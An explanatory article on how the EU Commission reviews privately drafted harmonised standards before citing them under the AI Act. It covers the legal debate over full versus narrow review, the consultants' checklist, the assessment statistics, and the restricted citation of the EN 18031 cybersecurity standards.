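# Judicial and administrative review of privately drafted AI safety standards

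## How a privately drafted standard gains legal force

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to make, test or manage something, such as the shape of an electrical plug or the steps of a security audit. Private organisations write most standards, and firms are usually free to ignore them. European Union product laws, however, set general obligations, called essential requirements, and leave the technical detail to private standards bodies. When a firm follows one of the resulting standards, the law presumes that its product meets the obligations the standard covers. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, uses the same arrangement.

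Legislators relied on private standards bodies to fill in the technical details of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI. A system is high-risk if it has a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications, or if it serves as a safety component in a regulated product such as a medical device. These systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and people must be able to oversee them. The Act does not specify how many errors are too many, or how to count them. That work has gone to two private associations, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies and committees.

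### From request to citation

The general procedure comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which covers standards for all kinds of products. It starts when the European Commission, the EU's executive, sends the standards bodies a standardisation request, a formal mandate that sets out what to draft and by when. Before sending it, the Commission must consult the standards bodies and the stakeholder organisations that the EU funds, and it needs the backing of a committee of Member State representatives. The standards bodies then have one month to accept or decline. The regulation calls for standards that are "market-driven", are based on consensus, and take account of the public interest and the policy aims in the request. These criteria can conflict, and the regulation does not rank them.

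The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to draft AI standards in May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal. Both bodies accepted, as the Commission noted when it later amended the request. According to the Commission's public guidance, the request covers ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system against the law).

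A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The two associations set it up in June 2021, almost two years before the request arrived. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, worked on the first AI standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Several EU officials attend JTC 21's meetings as "European Counsellors". They do not write the text, but they can point out quality problems and departures from the Act early. The Commission also relies on harmonised standards (HAS) consultants, outside experts who check the drafts against the law on its behalf.

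Once a draft is ready, the national standards bodies open it to public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and later vote on the final text. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard. At this point it has no special legal status, and a firm that follows it gets no presumption of conformity with the law.

A standard's legal effect depends on citation, the publication of its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The Commission and the standards bodies together assess whether the standard meets the request. If it also satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission must cite it "without delay". The published reasoning can be short. In the Commission's decision on EN ISO 20387, a standard for biobanks, one recital records that the Commission and CEN assessed the standard against the request, and the next records that it satisfies the requirements it aims to cover.

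The Official Journal prints only a standard's number and title. The European Commission (2026), for example, cited six standards for digital product passports in a table with one line for each. A reader can see there that "EN 18219:2026 Digital product passport – Unique identifiers" now has legal effect, but has to get its rules from a standards body.

By late October 2026, one AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management, had completed the whole process. It went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18286*), and its citation took effect on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

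A harmonised standard is one that a private body has drafted at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The word "harmonised" refers to the common rules that these laws create across the EU. A standard can be called harmonised before the Commission has approved its text.

### The presumption of conformity under Article 40

For AI systems, citation takes its legal effect from Article 40 of the EU AI Act. Under Article 40(1), the law presumes that a high-risk system or general-purpose AI model meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to cited standards, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A provider that follows a cited robustness standard therefore gets no presumption of conformity on human oversight. If a standard covers only half of a requirement, the provider must show by other means that its system meets the other half. Each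 cited AI standard will carry an annex that maps its clauses to provisions of the Act, to show what the standard covers. The Commission can also cite a standard with restrictions, which withhold the presumption from named parts of it.

The presumption can be rebutted, but the European Commission's guidance on AI standards explains that the burden of proof is on public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. A provider that ignores the standards may still put its system on the market, but it has to show from scratch that its own methods satisfy the Act. The Commission lists a lower risk of legal challenge among the benefits for providers. If the standard is faulty, however, every provider that follows it will share the fault and still hold the presumption, and an authority that finds a dangerous system has to argue against a document the Commission has approved.

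Cited standards can also affect whether a product is independently assessed. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without a third party, if it has applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI only if the manufacturer has also applied either harmonised standards that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems or common specifications. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself and that can replace a missing or deficient standard. A weak standard could therefore allow these products to skip the outside inspection that might have exposed its weakness.

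Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the presumption in Article 40 extends to Article 17, which requires a quality management system. Article 40's first paragraph attaches the presumption to Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, which contains the technical requirements, and Article 17 is in Section 3. A paragraph that the 2026 regulation added to Article 40 refers to a presumption for both sections, but only in an instruction to the Commission to request more standards, specifically ones that help firms comply with the AI Act and other product laws together.

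Article 40 also covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. No standards exist for them under the Act because the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, according to the latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission instead points developers to a Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. For now, the question of who checks private AI standards is in practice about high-risk systems.

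### When the requirements start to apply

The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, with a later date for AI that falls under EU product safety law. The 2026 regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI under product safety law.

Late standards were one of the main reasons the European Union postponed the requirements. CEN and CENELEC missed their initial deadline of April 2025. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. In the preamble to the amending regulation, the European Union says that delays in standards, common specifications and other guidance, together with the slow appointment of national authorities, threaten the rules' effective start and raise costs. Standards are optional, so the legislators could have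 let the requirements apply without them. Their decision not to suggests that in practice firms and regulators regard the standards as the working version of the law.

Only the sections on high-risk classification, requirements and obligations have been postponed. Article 40 is in a later section and has applied since August 2026, so the Commission can cite AI standards well before anyone has to comply with the requirements behind them. As of December 2026, the standards bodies have a year to finish the remaining texts, and the Commission has to assess them within the same year if they are to be ready for the first compliance date. This time pressure gives everyone a reason to accept an imperfect text.

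The general procedure may change as well. The German occupational safety body KAN reported in mid-2026 that the Commission intended to propose revising the 2012 regulation by the end of the third quarter, as part of a wider "European Product Act" (*Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*).

### Two ways a standard can fail

Suppose a standard for AI systems that rank emergency calls by urgency includes a robustness test, which a system passes if it correctly ranks at least 95% of 10,000 recorded calls replayed with background noise. One system scores 97%, but all the recordings come from adult native speakers. In real use, 8% of callers are children or people with strong accents, and the system ranks only 60% of their calls correctly. Its accuracy in service is 0.92 × 97% + 0.08 × 60%, or about 94%. The system has met the standard, but it is hard to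 see how it could meet the Act's requirement. The standard is technically inadequate because a product can meet it and still fail the legal requirement.

Suppose a standard for tools that sort job applications requires each provider to test its tool on at least five million past applications. Employees of the largest provider proposed that figure in the drafting committee. A few hundred thousand applications would be enough to measure the error rate reliably, but their firm holds six million and its nearest rival holds two million. This is a captured standard, meaning that some of its drafters shaped it to serve their own interests.

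Neither example has the other's defect. The committee that wrote the emergency-call test may have been balanced and sincere and used the recordings it had. The job-application threshold may be safe, since every tool that passes has had more testing than it needed, but it harms rival suppliers and, through higher prices, their customers. A standard can also have both defects. If the same supplier had persuaded the committee to set the permitted error rate just above that of its own product, and that rate were too lax for the Act, the standard would be both captured and inadequate. Critics of private standards usually have this case in mind.

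ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, helps organisations set up a management system for AI. The European Commission found that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new European standard instead. ISO/IEC 42001 was never meant to implement the Act, so it can be inadequate for that law and still be good for its intended purpose.

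Inadequacy and capture call for different evidence. To detect an inadequate standard, a reviewer has to compare the test with the legal requirement and, ideally, run the test on systems with known faults. The text of a captured standard may look sound, so a reviewer would want to know who sat on the committee, who proposed the figure, what the alternatives were and who objected.

The written tests in EU law fit the first task better. Under the European Union's 2012 regulation, the Commission's duty to cite a standard depends on whether the standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover. The outcome of a formal objection, the procedure by which a government or the European Parliament contests a standard, depends on nearly the same question. A captured standard that satisfies the requirements would pass both tests. The law deals with capture mostly through procedural duties. One paragraph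 of Article 40 of the AI Act requires participants in standardisation both to seek a balanced representation of interests and to promote investment, innovation and the competitiveness of the EU market, but citation does not depend on whether they succeed at either.

### The checkpoints in order

Someone can catch a defective standard at eight points between the request and a possible court case. The table lists them in their usual order, although governments can also object formally before citation.

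| Checkpoint | Who may act | Legal effect of the standard at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission, with the backing of a committee of Member States; the standards bodies may decline | None |
| Drafting | Experts who join through national standards bodies; Commission officials and HAS consultants may comment | None |
| Public enquiry and vote | Anyone may comment through a national standards body; only the national members vote | None |
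| Assessment | The Commission, together with CEN and CENELEC | None |
| Citation | The Commission | The presumption of conformity begins |
| Formal objection | A Member State or the European Parliament; the Commission decides | None yet, or already in force |
| Safeguard procedure | A national authority that bans or recalls a product; an EU check on that measure follows | In force |
| Court | A party that brings a case | Depends on the case |

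Under the safeguard procedure, the EU reviews a national ban or recall and can trace a product's fault to the standard behind it. This is the only checkpoint that starts from a product that has reached users, when a flaw that nobody saw on paper is most likely to show. It cannot work this way for high-risk AI until the requirements apply, in December 2027 at the earliest, so evidence on how well the later checks perform has to come from older sectors.

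Companies, consumer groups and individual citizens can influence a standard while the committee drafts it and during the enquiry, but their formal role shrinks after that. Stakeholder organisations cannot lodge a formal objection, although the Commission has to notify them before it decides on one. A consumer group that discovers the gap in the emergency-call test after citation would have to persuade a government, the European Parliament or a national authority to act, or find a way to bring the matter to court.

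## What the law requires the Commission to check before citation

Articles 10(5) and 10(6) of the European Union's 2012 regulation govern how a finished private standard gains a legal presumption. Article 10(5) requires the Commission to assess, together with the standards bodies, whether the documents they drafted comply with its initial request. Article 10(6) requires the Commission to publish the reference of any standard that satisfies the EU legal requirements "which it aims to cover". Lawyers disagree about how much checking Article 10(6) requires. In a full review, Commission officials would judge for themselves whether, for instance, a robustness test is good enough for the AI Act, while in a narrow review they would mainly confirm that the standards bodies had delivered what the Commission requested.

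The choice matters most for technically inadequate standards, because a committee can deliver everything the Commission requested and still write a test that dangerous systems pass.

### What the two paragraphs compare

The Commission compares a standard with the request under Article 10(5) and with the law itself under Article 10(6). Either comparison can expose a gap that the other misses.

The emergency-call standard uses recordings only from adult native speakers. If the request asked for tests on the full range of likely callers, the standard fails under Article 10(5) because the committee did not deliver what the Commission ordered. If the request asked only for "a robustness test", the standard complies with it, and officials will find the gap only by comparing the standard with the AI Act. The drafters could also declare in the annex that the standard covers robustness only for adult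 native speakers. It would then satisfy the requirements "which it aims to cover" because the annex limits what those are. Providers would get no presumption of conformity for other callers, and only a comparison with the request would show the omission.

Article 10(6) does not mention the request, so its wording leaves open whether failing to meet the request is enough on its own to block citation. It also does not expressly require a check, whereas Article 10(5) does ("shall assess"). Under Article 10(6), the Commission "shall publish" where a standard satisfies the requirements. Someone has to decide whether it does, but the paragraph does not describe how.

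The duty to publish "without delay" also leaves the Commission no obvious room to reject a standard that meets the legal requirements but was drafted by an unbalanced committee. The committee of national governments votes on the request and takes part again in decisions on formal objections, but Article 10(6) gives it no role in an ordinary citation.

According to the European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016), a note for its officials, publication of a reference is not automatic. Officials must first verify the conditions in Article 10(6) and, "where relevant", assess them. The words "where relevant" leave officials some choice about how deeply to check.

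In February 2026 the European Commission again described its checks, to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It placed the evaluation under Article 10(5), but said the purpose was to ensure that standards "fully meet the intended objectives" of the sector's legislation, which is the comparison in Article 10(6). For AI standards, it promised that officials would assess both compliance with the request and the level of protection against the Act's essential requirements. It remains disputed whether the law obliges the Commission to check more than compliance with the request, how far it must go, and whether a court could strike down a citation because officials did not check thoroughly enough.

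### The case for full review

Tretow (2026) makes the most developed argument for full review in *Die Prüfungskompetenz der Europäischen Kommission bei der Veröffentlichung von harmonisierten Normen*, a German journal article on the Commission's power to review standards before it cites them. He argues from the wording that a standard has to satisfy requirements laid down in legislation, and that the only way to tell whether it does is to compare its content with that legislation. In his view, the check also extends to the EU treaties and fundamental rights.

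Tretow's second ground is the democratic deficit. Unelected private bodies give abstract laws their practical meaning, which makes them close to legislators. He concedes that a stricter legality check does not make this arrangement democratic in any strong sense. But he argues that the EU draws much of its legitimacy from rule-bound institutions following set procedures, and that private quasi-legislation weakens this source too unless a public institution examines the result.

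Even under full review, Tretow would let Commission officials rely on the experts for technical detail as long as nothing points to a problem. If officials receive signs from any source that a standard may break the law, they must investigate before citing it. The more a standard settles ethical or political questions, the more they must check for themselves. The Court of Justice could then review the citation as fully as the Commission could have reviewed the standard.

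According to Tretow, the German scholars Gerdemann and Wöbbeking reach a similar result for AI alone in a commentary on the AI Act. They assumed that the general law allows only a formal check, and concluded that this would be unlawful for AI standards because their drafters make political choices. They therefore treat the Commission as adopting a standard's content as its own when it cites the standard. They also point out that the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications where standards do not adequately address fundamental rights, a power that makes little sense if the Commission never examines how standards address them. Tretow agrees with the outcome but sees no reason to single out AI, because a very strict safety margin for building materials also restricts manufacturers' rights for the sake of public health, and somebody has to decide whether that restriction is justified.

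An older argument comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), which concerned a scheme that evened out the cost of scrap metal for steelmakers. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had left two private-law bodies to run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel firm, contested the High Authority's decision on the sum it had to pay. The High Authority admitted that it had adopted the bodies' figures without being able to add anything to them. The Court of Justice annulled the decision, holding that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it supervises their use, but may not hand over a discretion wide enough to let the delegate make economic policy.

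If CEN and CENELEC decide how much error the AI Act tolerates, and the Commission publishes the reference after a formal comparison, the Commission has adopted their figure, much as the High Authority adopted someone else's.

Critics of this argument deny that any delegation takes place, because the standards bodies cannot bind anyone and a firm may ignore their documents and prove compliance another way. The Commission's description partly supports them, since it told the Ombudsman that a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only after its reference appears in the Official Journal. On that account, though, the legal effect comes entirely from the Commission's act. The critics' reply therefore works only if the Commission properly checks the standard before citing it, so that citation is a decision and not just a formal acceptance of what the standards bodies wrote.

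*Meroni* may also require more than supporters of full review want. The Court held that the institution must make the policy choice itself, not that good supervision cures the transfer of a wide discretion. It softened this in 2014, when it allowed an EU financial regulator some discretion because the law closely limited its powers and courts could review their use. CEN and CENELEC, however, are private associations, and their discretion under a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" is not closely limited. If setting that level is a policy choice, the Commission would have to be free to choose a different one, but in an ordinary citation decision it can only accept, restrict or refuse a standard, not rewrite it.

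### The case for a narrower check

Dingemann and Kottmann give the fullest statement of the narrow reading in a 2020 legal opinion for the German economics ministry, which Tretow quotes at length in order to disagree. In their view, the Commission compares the standard with its request, and this comparison can be quite detailed but mainly concerns form, completeness and internal logic. Officials examine the substance in depth, they say, only if there are concrete signs of a defect, above all after a formal objection, and then only together with the committee of Member State representatives. Several later authors changed "largely formal" to "purely formal", which made the position look weaker than it is.

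One of their arguments concerns the committee of governments through which the EU normally controls the Commission's implementing decisions. The legislators left it out of Article 10(6), which would be odd if citation involved a contestable judgement about safety or rights. Tretow answers that any government can force a discussion by objecting, before or after citation, so a government that stays silent can still have a say. That explains why the system can work without a vote, but it assumes that governments read draft standards closely enough to know when to object.

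The other main argument concerns the purpose of the system. Since 1985, EU legislators have limited many product laws to essential requirements to avoid writing technical rules. Dingemann and Kottmann call this "legislative self-restraint". If Commission officials reopened every technical choice, they would take back the work legislators meant to give away, with fewer specialists than the committees have. Experts also spend years reaching a consensus that their competitors, national bodies and some public-interest groups can accept. They have less reason to spend that long if an official who took no part can replace the number they agreed on.

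The Commission described standardisation to the Ombudsman as private, market-driven and based on consensus. It said that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content, provided that the standard follows EU procedures and matches the law's essential requirements.

The Commission says it has no power to improve a standard that is already good enough, but it must check whether the standard is good enough before it can know that this limit applies. The statement also concerns drafting, when officials attend committee meetings as observers, rather than the decision to cite. The passage therefore supports respecting the experts' technical choices within the range the law allows, but not limiting review to a formal check. According to Tretow, the Commission at first rejected substantive review and later accepted it.

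The argument that expertise is scarce is also weaker for AI than for most products. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its own staff will assess AI standards and that an interim review had confirmed they have the skills. Those officials may still lack time, since the standards are late and the first compliance date is a year away, but that is a reason to hire reviewers and has little bearing on what Article 10(6) means.

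The narrow reading is strongest on purely technical matters. If a standard prescribes a file format for event logs, officials gain little by asking whether another format would have been better. Even Tretow would let them defer on such matters. The two readings differ on requirements that contain a value judgement.

### Acceptable bias as a test case

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. It sets no numerical limit on how much difference between groups is acceptable.

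Suppose a standard fills the gap for tools that sort job applications. A tool passes if the share of women it shortlists is at least 80% of the share of men. In a trial with 5,000 men and 5,000 women, one tool shortlists 1,000 men (20%) and 850 women (17%). The ratio is 85%, so the tool passes. But 1,500 of the men and 1,500 of the women are well qualified, and the tool shortlists 900 of these men and only 600 of these women. A well-qualified man has a 60% chance of being shortlisted, compared with 40% for a well-qualified woman. That ratio is 67%, so the tool would fail if the standard compared only well-qualified applicants.

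Both calculations are correct. Statisticians can explain how they differ, but the choice between them, and between an 80% and a 95% threshold, depends on what employers owe applicants.

In a narrow review, officials would find the bias test that the request called for. It has a clear measure and a threshold, and anyone can repeat it. They would find no contradictions in the document, so they would cite it. The treatment of qualified women would come up only if somebody brought evidence, and Dingemann and Kottmann would then allow a closer look together with the governments' committee. An advantage for a value judgement is that national governments, which answer to voters, would take part. But by default, the drafters' choice becomes the legal benchmark without any public body having considered it.

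Under full review, officials could not defer to the experts in this way, because the choice is not a technical one. They would ask whether a tool like this one can comply with the Act, and would probably notice the gap between qualified men and women. But to refuse the citation, they would have to explain why the Act requires a different measure, and the Act does not specify one. EU equality law forbids practices that put one sex at a particular disadvantage without good justification, but it sets no general percentage either. Officials who insisted on 90% would be making the value judgement themselves, with no more guidance from the legislators than the committee had.

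Full review would therefore let officials refuse a bias standard whose threshold was so loose that tools passing it would plainly break discrimination law. But there is a wide range between that point and perfect equality where several thresholds are lawful, and the drafters' choice among them would probably stand. Tretow likewise doubts that the Court of Justice would check content very strictly, since the legislators deliberately kept the AI Act's requirements abstract to leave the standards bodies room. Within that range, full review would mainly add accountability, because an institution that can be sued and questioned in Parliament would have reviewed and approved the threshold.

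Drafters can also avoid setting a number. A standard could require each provider to choose its own measure and threshold and write down the reasons. Such a standard would easily pass a narrow review, and every provider that kept the paperwork would hold the presumption of conformity, however large the gap its tool produced. In a full review, officials would have to ask whether a rule that guarantees nothing about the outcome can satisfy the Act. The Commission's checklist makes both approaches difficult for drafters, because a standard should neither interpret legal requirements, as a fixed threshold does with the word "appropriate", nor leave room for arbitrary choices, as an open threshold does by letting the firm choose.

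Captured standards are harder to catch under either reading. The standard that demands five million past job applications would pass a narrow review, and also a full review that looked only at the AI Act. Officials could catch it if, as Tretow proposes, they also checked it against the treaties and fundamental rights, because a threshold with no technical justification restricts the rival firms' freedom to do business. They would need to know that a few hundred thousand applications would be enough, and a balanced account of the committee's debate would be the quickest way to find this out.

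Dingemann and Kottmann hold that the Commission cannot refuse to cite a standard because of how a committee worked. They note that the regulation makes the proper involvement of small firms, consumers and other groups a condition for EU grants, and infer that failing to involve them can reduce the subsidy but does not affect the standard's validity. Tretow replies that the Commission would then have to publish standards it knew to be improperly made. He would let it refuse citation for serious breaches of the essential rules, among which he includes the rules on the request and the Article 10(1) requirements of consensus and regard for the public interest. He is less definite about the duties to include outside groups, which bind the standards bodies and the Member States rather than the Commission, and suggests that the courts should decide which procedural rules are mandatory.

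The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it must ensure that standards are developed in line with EU procedural law, a position closer to Tretow's. It also said that it holds no documents showing the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. Without that information, it is hard to see how officials could detect the kind of procedural breach that leads to capture. The Ombudsman has since pressed the Commission on this point in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

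### The revision of the regulation

Legislators could end much of this dispute by rewriting Article 10 in the revision of the regulation that the European Commission (2025) announced in January 2025. The Commission published its evaluation in July and opened a consultation that autumn. The revision's stated aims were faster standard-setting, more responsiveness to policy needs and easier participation for small firms. The consultation questionnaire, which the environmental group ECOS completed in *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision* (2025), listed the main challenges as speed, balanced participation, access to standards and the EU's influence on international standards, but did not include the depth of the Commission's own review.

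Others have raised the issue from opposite directions. The consumer body ANEC wants the law to state that the Commission bears final responsibility for harmonised standards. That would make a formal comparison harder to defend, since an institution can hardly answer for content it has not examined. Such a provision would not by itself settle how strict officials should be about a bias threshold.

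CEN and CENELEC want the Commission to have a deadline for its assessment. Their complaint is understandable, because a finished standard has no legal effect while it awaits assessment, and "without delay" sets no date. A deadline would do little harm if the Commission only had to explain missing it. But if standards were cited automatically once the deadline passed, those with the hardest questions would be the most likely to be cited without a full review, because they take longest to assess. A sensible deadline would pause whenever officials sent a reasoned query to the drafters.

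Orgalim, which represents manufacturers in Europe's technology industries, instead asks legislators to keep the regulation consistent with the EU's general framework for product law and its rules on market surveillance, and supports revising all three together. Tretow reads Article 10(6) the same way for every product law, so a deeper check only for AI standards would be inconsistent with that reading.

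The Commission published its proposal to repeal and replace the 2012 regulation on 6 October 2026. 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note, gives its number as COM(2026) 780 and assigns it to the Council's competitiveness ministers. The Swedish government issued a memorandum on the proposal in November, Regeringskansliet's *Förslag till revidering av EU:s standardiseringsförordning* (2026). Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and the new law applies, the Commission will continue to assess AI standards under the current Article 10. Because the first compliance date is in December 2027, it could well assess most of the first set of standards under that article.

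Small firms' organisations responded quickly, mostly about their own representation in standardisation. In a statement in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited warned that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, welcomes the proposal's aims and calls for stronger representation. Better representation would help guard against capture at the drafting stage, where a rival supplier could have spoken up about the five million applications.

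Several changes in the EU's standardisation proposal would add to what the Commission has to check. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the proposal aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clarify when common specifications can be used instead. The proposal would also let firms use interim outputs to support conformity, allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the system, and open the work to other standards organisations.

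An interim output has been discussed less than a finished standard, so a reviewer has more reason to examine it closely. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the proposal also provides for a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation. Legislators could task the centre with supplying the technical reviewers the Commission has often lacked.

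External specifications would be the hardest test of the narrow reading. According to Nieuws.nl's *EU-normen buiten Europa* (2026), the proposal would in exceptional cases accept standards set outside the EU, including for AI. If a committee elsewhere wrote a specification for its own purposes, officials would have no Commission request to compare it with and could only judge its content against the law.

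## Commission assessments and refusals to cite

Lawyers disagree about how closely the law requires the Commission to check a standard, but the Commission has developed its own practice. Since 2018 its HAS consultants have checked draft standards against EU law, and the Commission turned down more than a third of the new standards it received between 2018 and 2020. Almost all of this record concerns ordinary products, because the Commission cited its first AI standard only in October 2026.

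### The consultants

The HAS consultants replaced an earlier group of advisers who helped the standards bodies check drafts against the Commission's requests. Few standards made it through under the old arrangement, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 from 2016 to 2020* (2022), a report to the European Parliament and the Council. In March 2017 the Commission had a backlog of 596 finished standards. It also had a legal reason to check the standards it cited more carefully, because the Court of Justice had held in *James Elliott* that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

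*The European Standardisation System at a Crossroads* (2023), a study by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, reports that the Commission took over management of the consultants and contracted Ernst & Young to find an expert for each standard.

The consultants may not draft or negotiate the text. They report on whether a draft satisfies EU law, and the Commission decides whether to cite the standard. They usually report on the same standard two to four times, so a committee can learn of problems while it still has time to fix them. The standards bodies can choose whether to use the service, but a committee that skips it risks learning of a defect only after finishing the standard.

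CERRE doubts that assessing a standard can be kept separate from drafting it in practice. A consultant who follows a standard from beginning to end gains a voice in the committee, and perhaps a veto. If the consultant warns that a clause will fail, the committee will probably rewrite it, whatever the contract says about who does the drafting. This could be an advantage for someone worried about capture, since the consultant does not work for any of the firms on the committee. But CERRE points out that members who lost an argument could try to reopen it through the consultant.

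### The checklist

Consultants work from a report template that the Commission developed from its general guidance on standardisation. CERRE's account of it has three steps.

The first step covers formalities. The consultant checks, for instance, whether the drafting was open and inclusive, and how the standard handles normative references, meaning other documents whose rules it makes its own. These references can be important. If a standard tells firms to measure noise by "the current method" in another document, a later revision of that document could change the method, and the presumption of conformity would then rest on a rule that the Commission never saw.

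Next, the consultant checks that the standard clearly identifies which essential requirements it supports and contains no binding rules on other matters.

In the last step, the consultant reviews the standard's content, asking whether it interprets EU law beyond what the Commission requested, favours one firm over others, or gives firms choices that would let them get around a requirement. The checklist also calls for reproducible tests and for requirements on the product, not on the firm. Finally, the consultant must say whether the standard satisfies the law it is meant to support.

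The emergency-call standard would pass most of this assessment because its test is reproducible, applies to the product and leaves the supplier no choice. Only the final question could reveal that the recordings lack children and strong accents, and the consultant would have to think of those gaps unprompted.

For the job-application standard, the useful question is whether the text favours one firm. This is one of the few points where EU procedure includes a direct check for capture. Without knowledge of the market, a consultant might take the threshold of five million applications for a cautious choice and not ask why it was set there.

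The rule about products and firms fits AI less well because the AI Act requires providers to run a quality management system, and a standard for such a system has to specify how a firm organises its work. The Commission has already adapted its checklist for some laws, including those on radio equipment and electromagnetic interference, so it could do the same for AI.

### Assessment results from 2018 to 2021

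By 9 December 2021 the contractor had received 3,312 requests for assessments under 21 EU laws, and consultants had processed 2,944 of them. The European Commission reported that only 27.58% of those assessments were positive. It attributed this mainly to "inadequacy with EU law" and concluded that the drafting committees had to do better.

The percentage may make the standards look worse than they were, because the contractor counted every assessment separately. Suppose consultants assess each standard four times, find faults in the first three drafts and approve the last. Every standard would succeed, but only 25% of the assessments would be positive. The share of positive assessments can therefore be low even when consultants find mistakes early and committees correct them.

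The figures for finished standards are more informative. The Commission received 1,009 new standards between 2018 and 2020. Their status as of December 2021 was as follows.

| Outcome | Standards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 576 | 57% |
| About to be cited | 17 | 2% |
| Not accepted | 371 | 37% |
| Awaiting a decision | 45 | 4% |

Drafting committees had finished all of these texts, and most of them could have had a consultant's advice during drafting. A 37% refusal rate is high at that stage.

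The total includes 267 amendments and 76 corrections to existing standards, and the Commission did not report how many of these it refused. When it refuses an amendment, the older version usually stays in the Official Journal and continues to give firms the presumption of conformity. If the amendment fixed a safety problem but had a legal flaw, the refusal would leave the problem in place. This is a real risk because most of the harmonised standards now cited are more than five years old, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025).

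CERRE looked at a longer period for one organisation, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which drafts harmonised standards for communications equipment. The Commission cited almost all of ETSI's earlier harmonised standards within a few years of publication, but a little over half of those ETSI began after 2015. The gap remained when CERRE used survival analysis to account for newer standards having had less time to reach the Official Journal. If the Commission had not cited a standard within about a year and a half of publication, it was unlikely ever to do so.

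Stricter review is the most likely cause, because earlier groups of ETSI standards, going back 20 years, had all reached the Official Journal at similar rates. But ETSI supplied only 34 of the 1,009 standards in the Commission's count, and CERRE had no comparable data for CEN and CENELEC, which are drafting the AI standards. An acceptance rate of almost 100% is also a poor benchmark, because ETSI's committees may have made very few serious mistakes in those years, or the Commission may seldom have looked for them.

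### EN 18031: cybersecurity standards cited with restrictions

EN 18031 is a set of three standards on the cybersecurity of radio equipment, which includes most devices that connect wirelessly to the internet. They support three requirements of the EU's radio equipment directive: devices must not harm networks, must protect personal data and must guard against fraud. The European Commission (2025) cited all three standards on 30 January 2025, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138, but with restrictions.

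One restriction concerns clauses 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2, which set password rules in all three standards. According to a guide from the Spanish Ministry for Digital Transformation, a manufacturer that applies these clauses gets no presumption of conformity if users can choose not to set and use a password.

A baby monitor with a camera may have a set-up screen that asks parents to choose a password but also has a "skip" button. Even if the manufacturer has followed the standard's password rules exactly, anyone on the network might be able to open the camera if a parent presses that button. The product meets the standard but probably does not comply with the law, so the standard is technically inadequate. If the manufacturer removes the button, the Commission's restriction on the standard no longer applies.

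Another restriction applies only to EN 18031-3, the fraud standard for devices that handle money. *Understanding EU Commission Implementation of Decision (EU) 2025/138*, a guide from the wireless module maker Ezurio, quotes clause 6.3.2.4, which sets criteria for judging whether a device installs software updates securely. Manufacturers can rely on digital signatures, secure communication, access control or some other method. The European Commission found that none of these is enough on its own where financial assets are at stake, so the criteria give no presumption of conformity with the fraud requirement. For example, if a payment terminal downloaded updates over an encrypted connection without checking who wrote them, an attacker who broke into the update server could send it malicious software over that connection.

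The European Commission also restricted EN 18031-2, the standard on personal data, for toys and childcare equipment. For these products, clauses 6.1.3 to 6.1.6 give no presumption of conformity if the product does not ensure that parents or guardians can control access.

The remaining restriction excludes sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" from the presumption of conformity. These sections contain explanations and no specifications, so firms could not conform to them anyway. The Spanish guide confirms that this restriction does not require manufacturers to have their products assessed by a third party.

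AI standards are likely to have similar weaknesses. Drafters can state the size of a plug in millimetres, but whether a product is "secure" or "appropriately robust" depends on what it does and who uses it. They therefore tend to list acceptable methods and let the firm choose. Each method may be reasonable for some uses, but a firm can choose the weakest one for a demanding use. For example, a standard on human oversight of AI could let providers choose between a stop button, regular checks on samples of decisions and a written warning to users. A provider of a medical triage system could then choose the warning.

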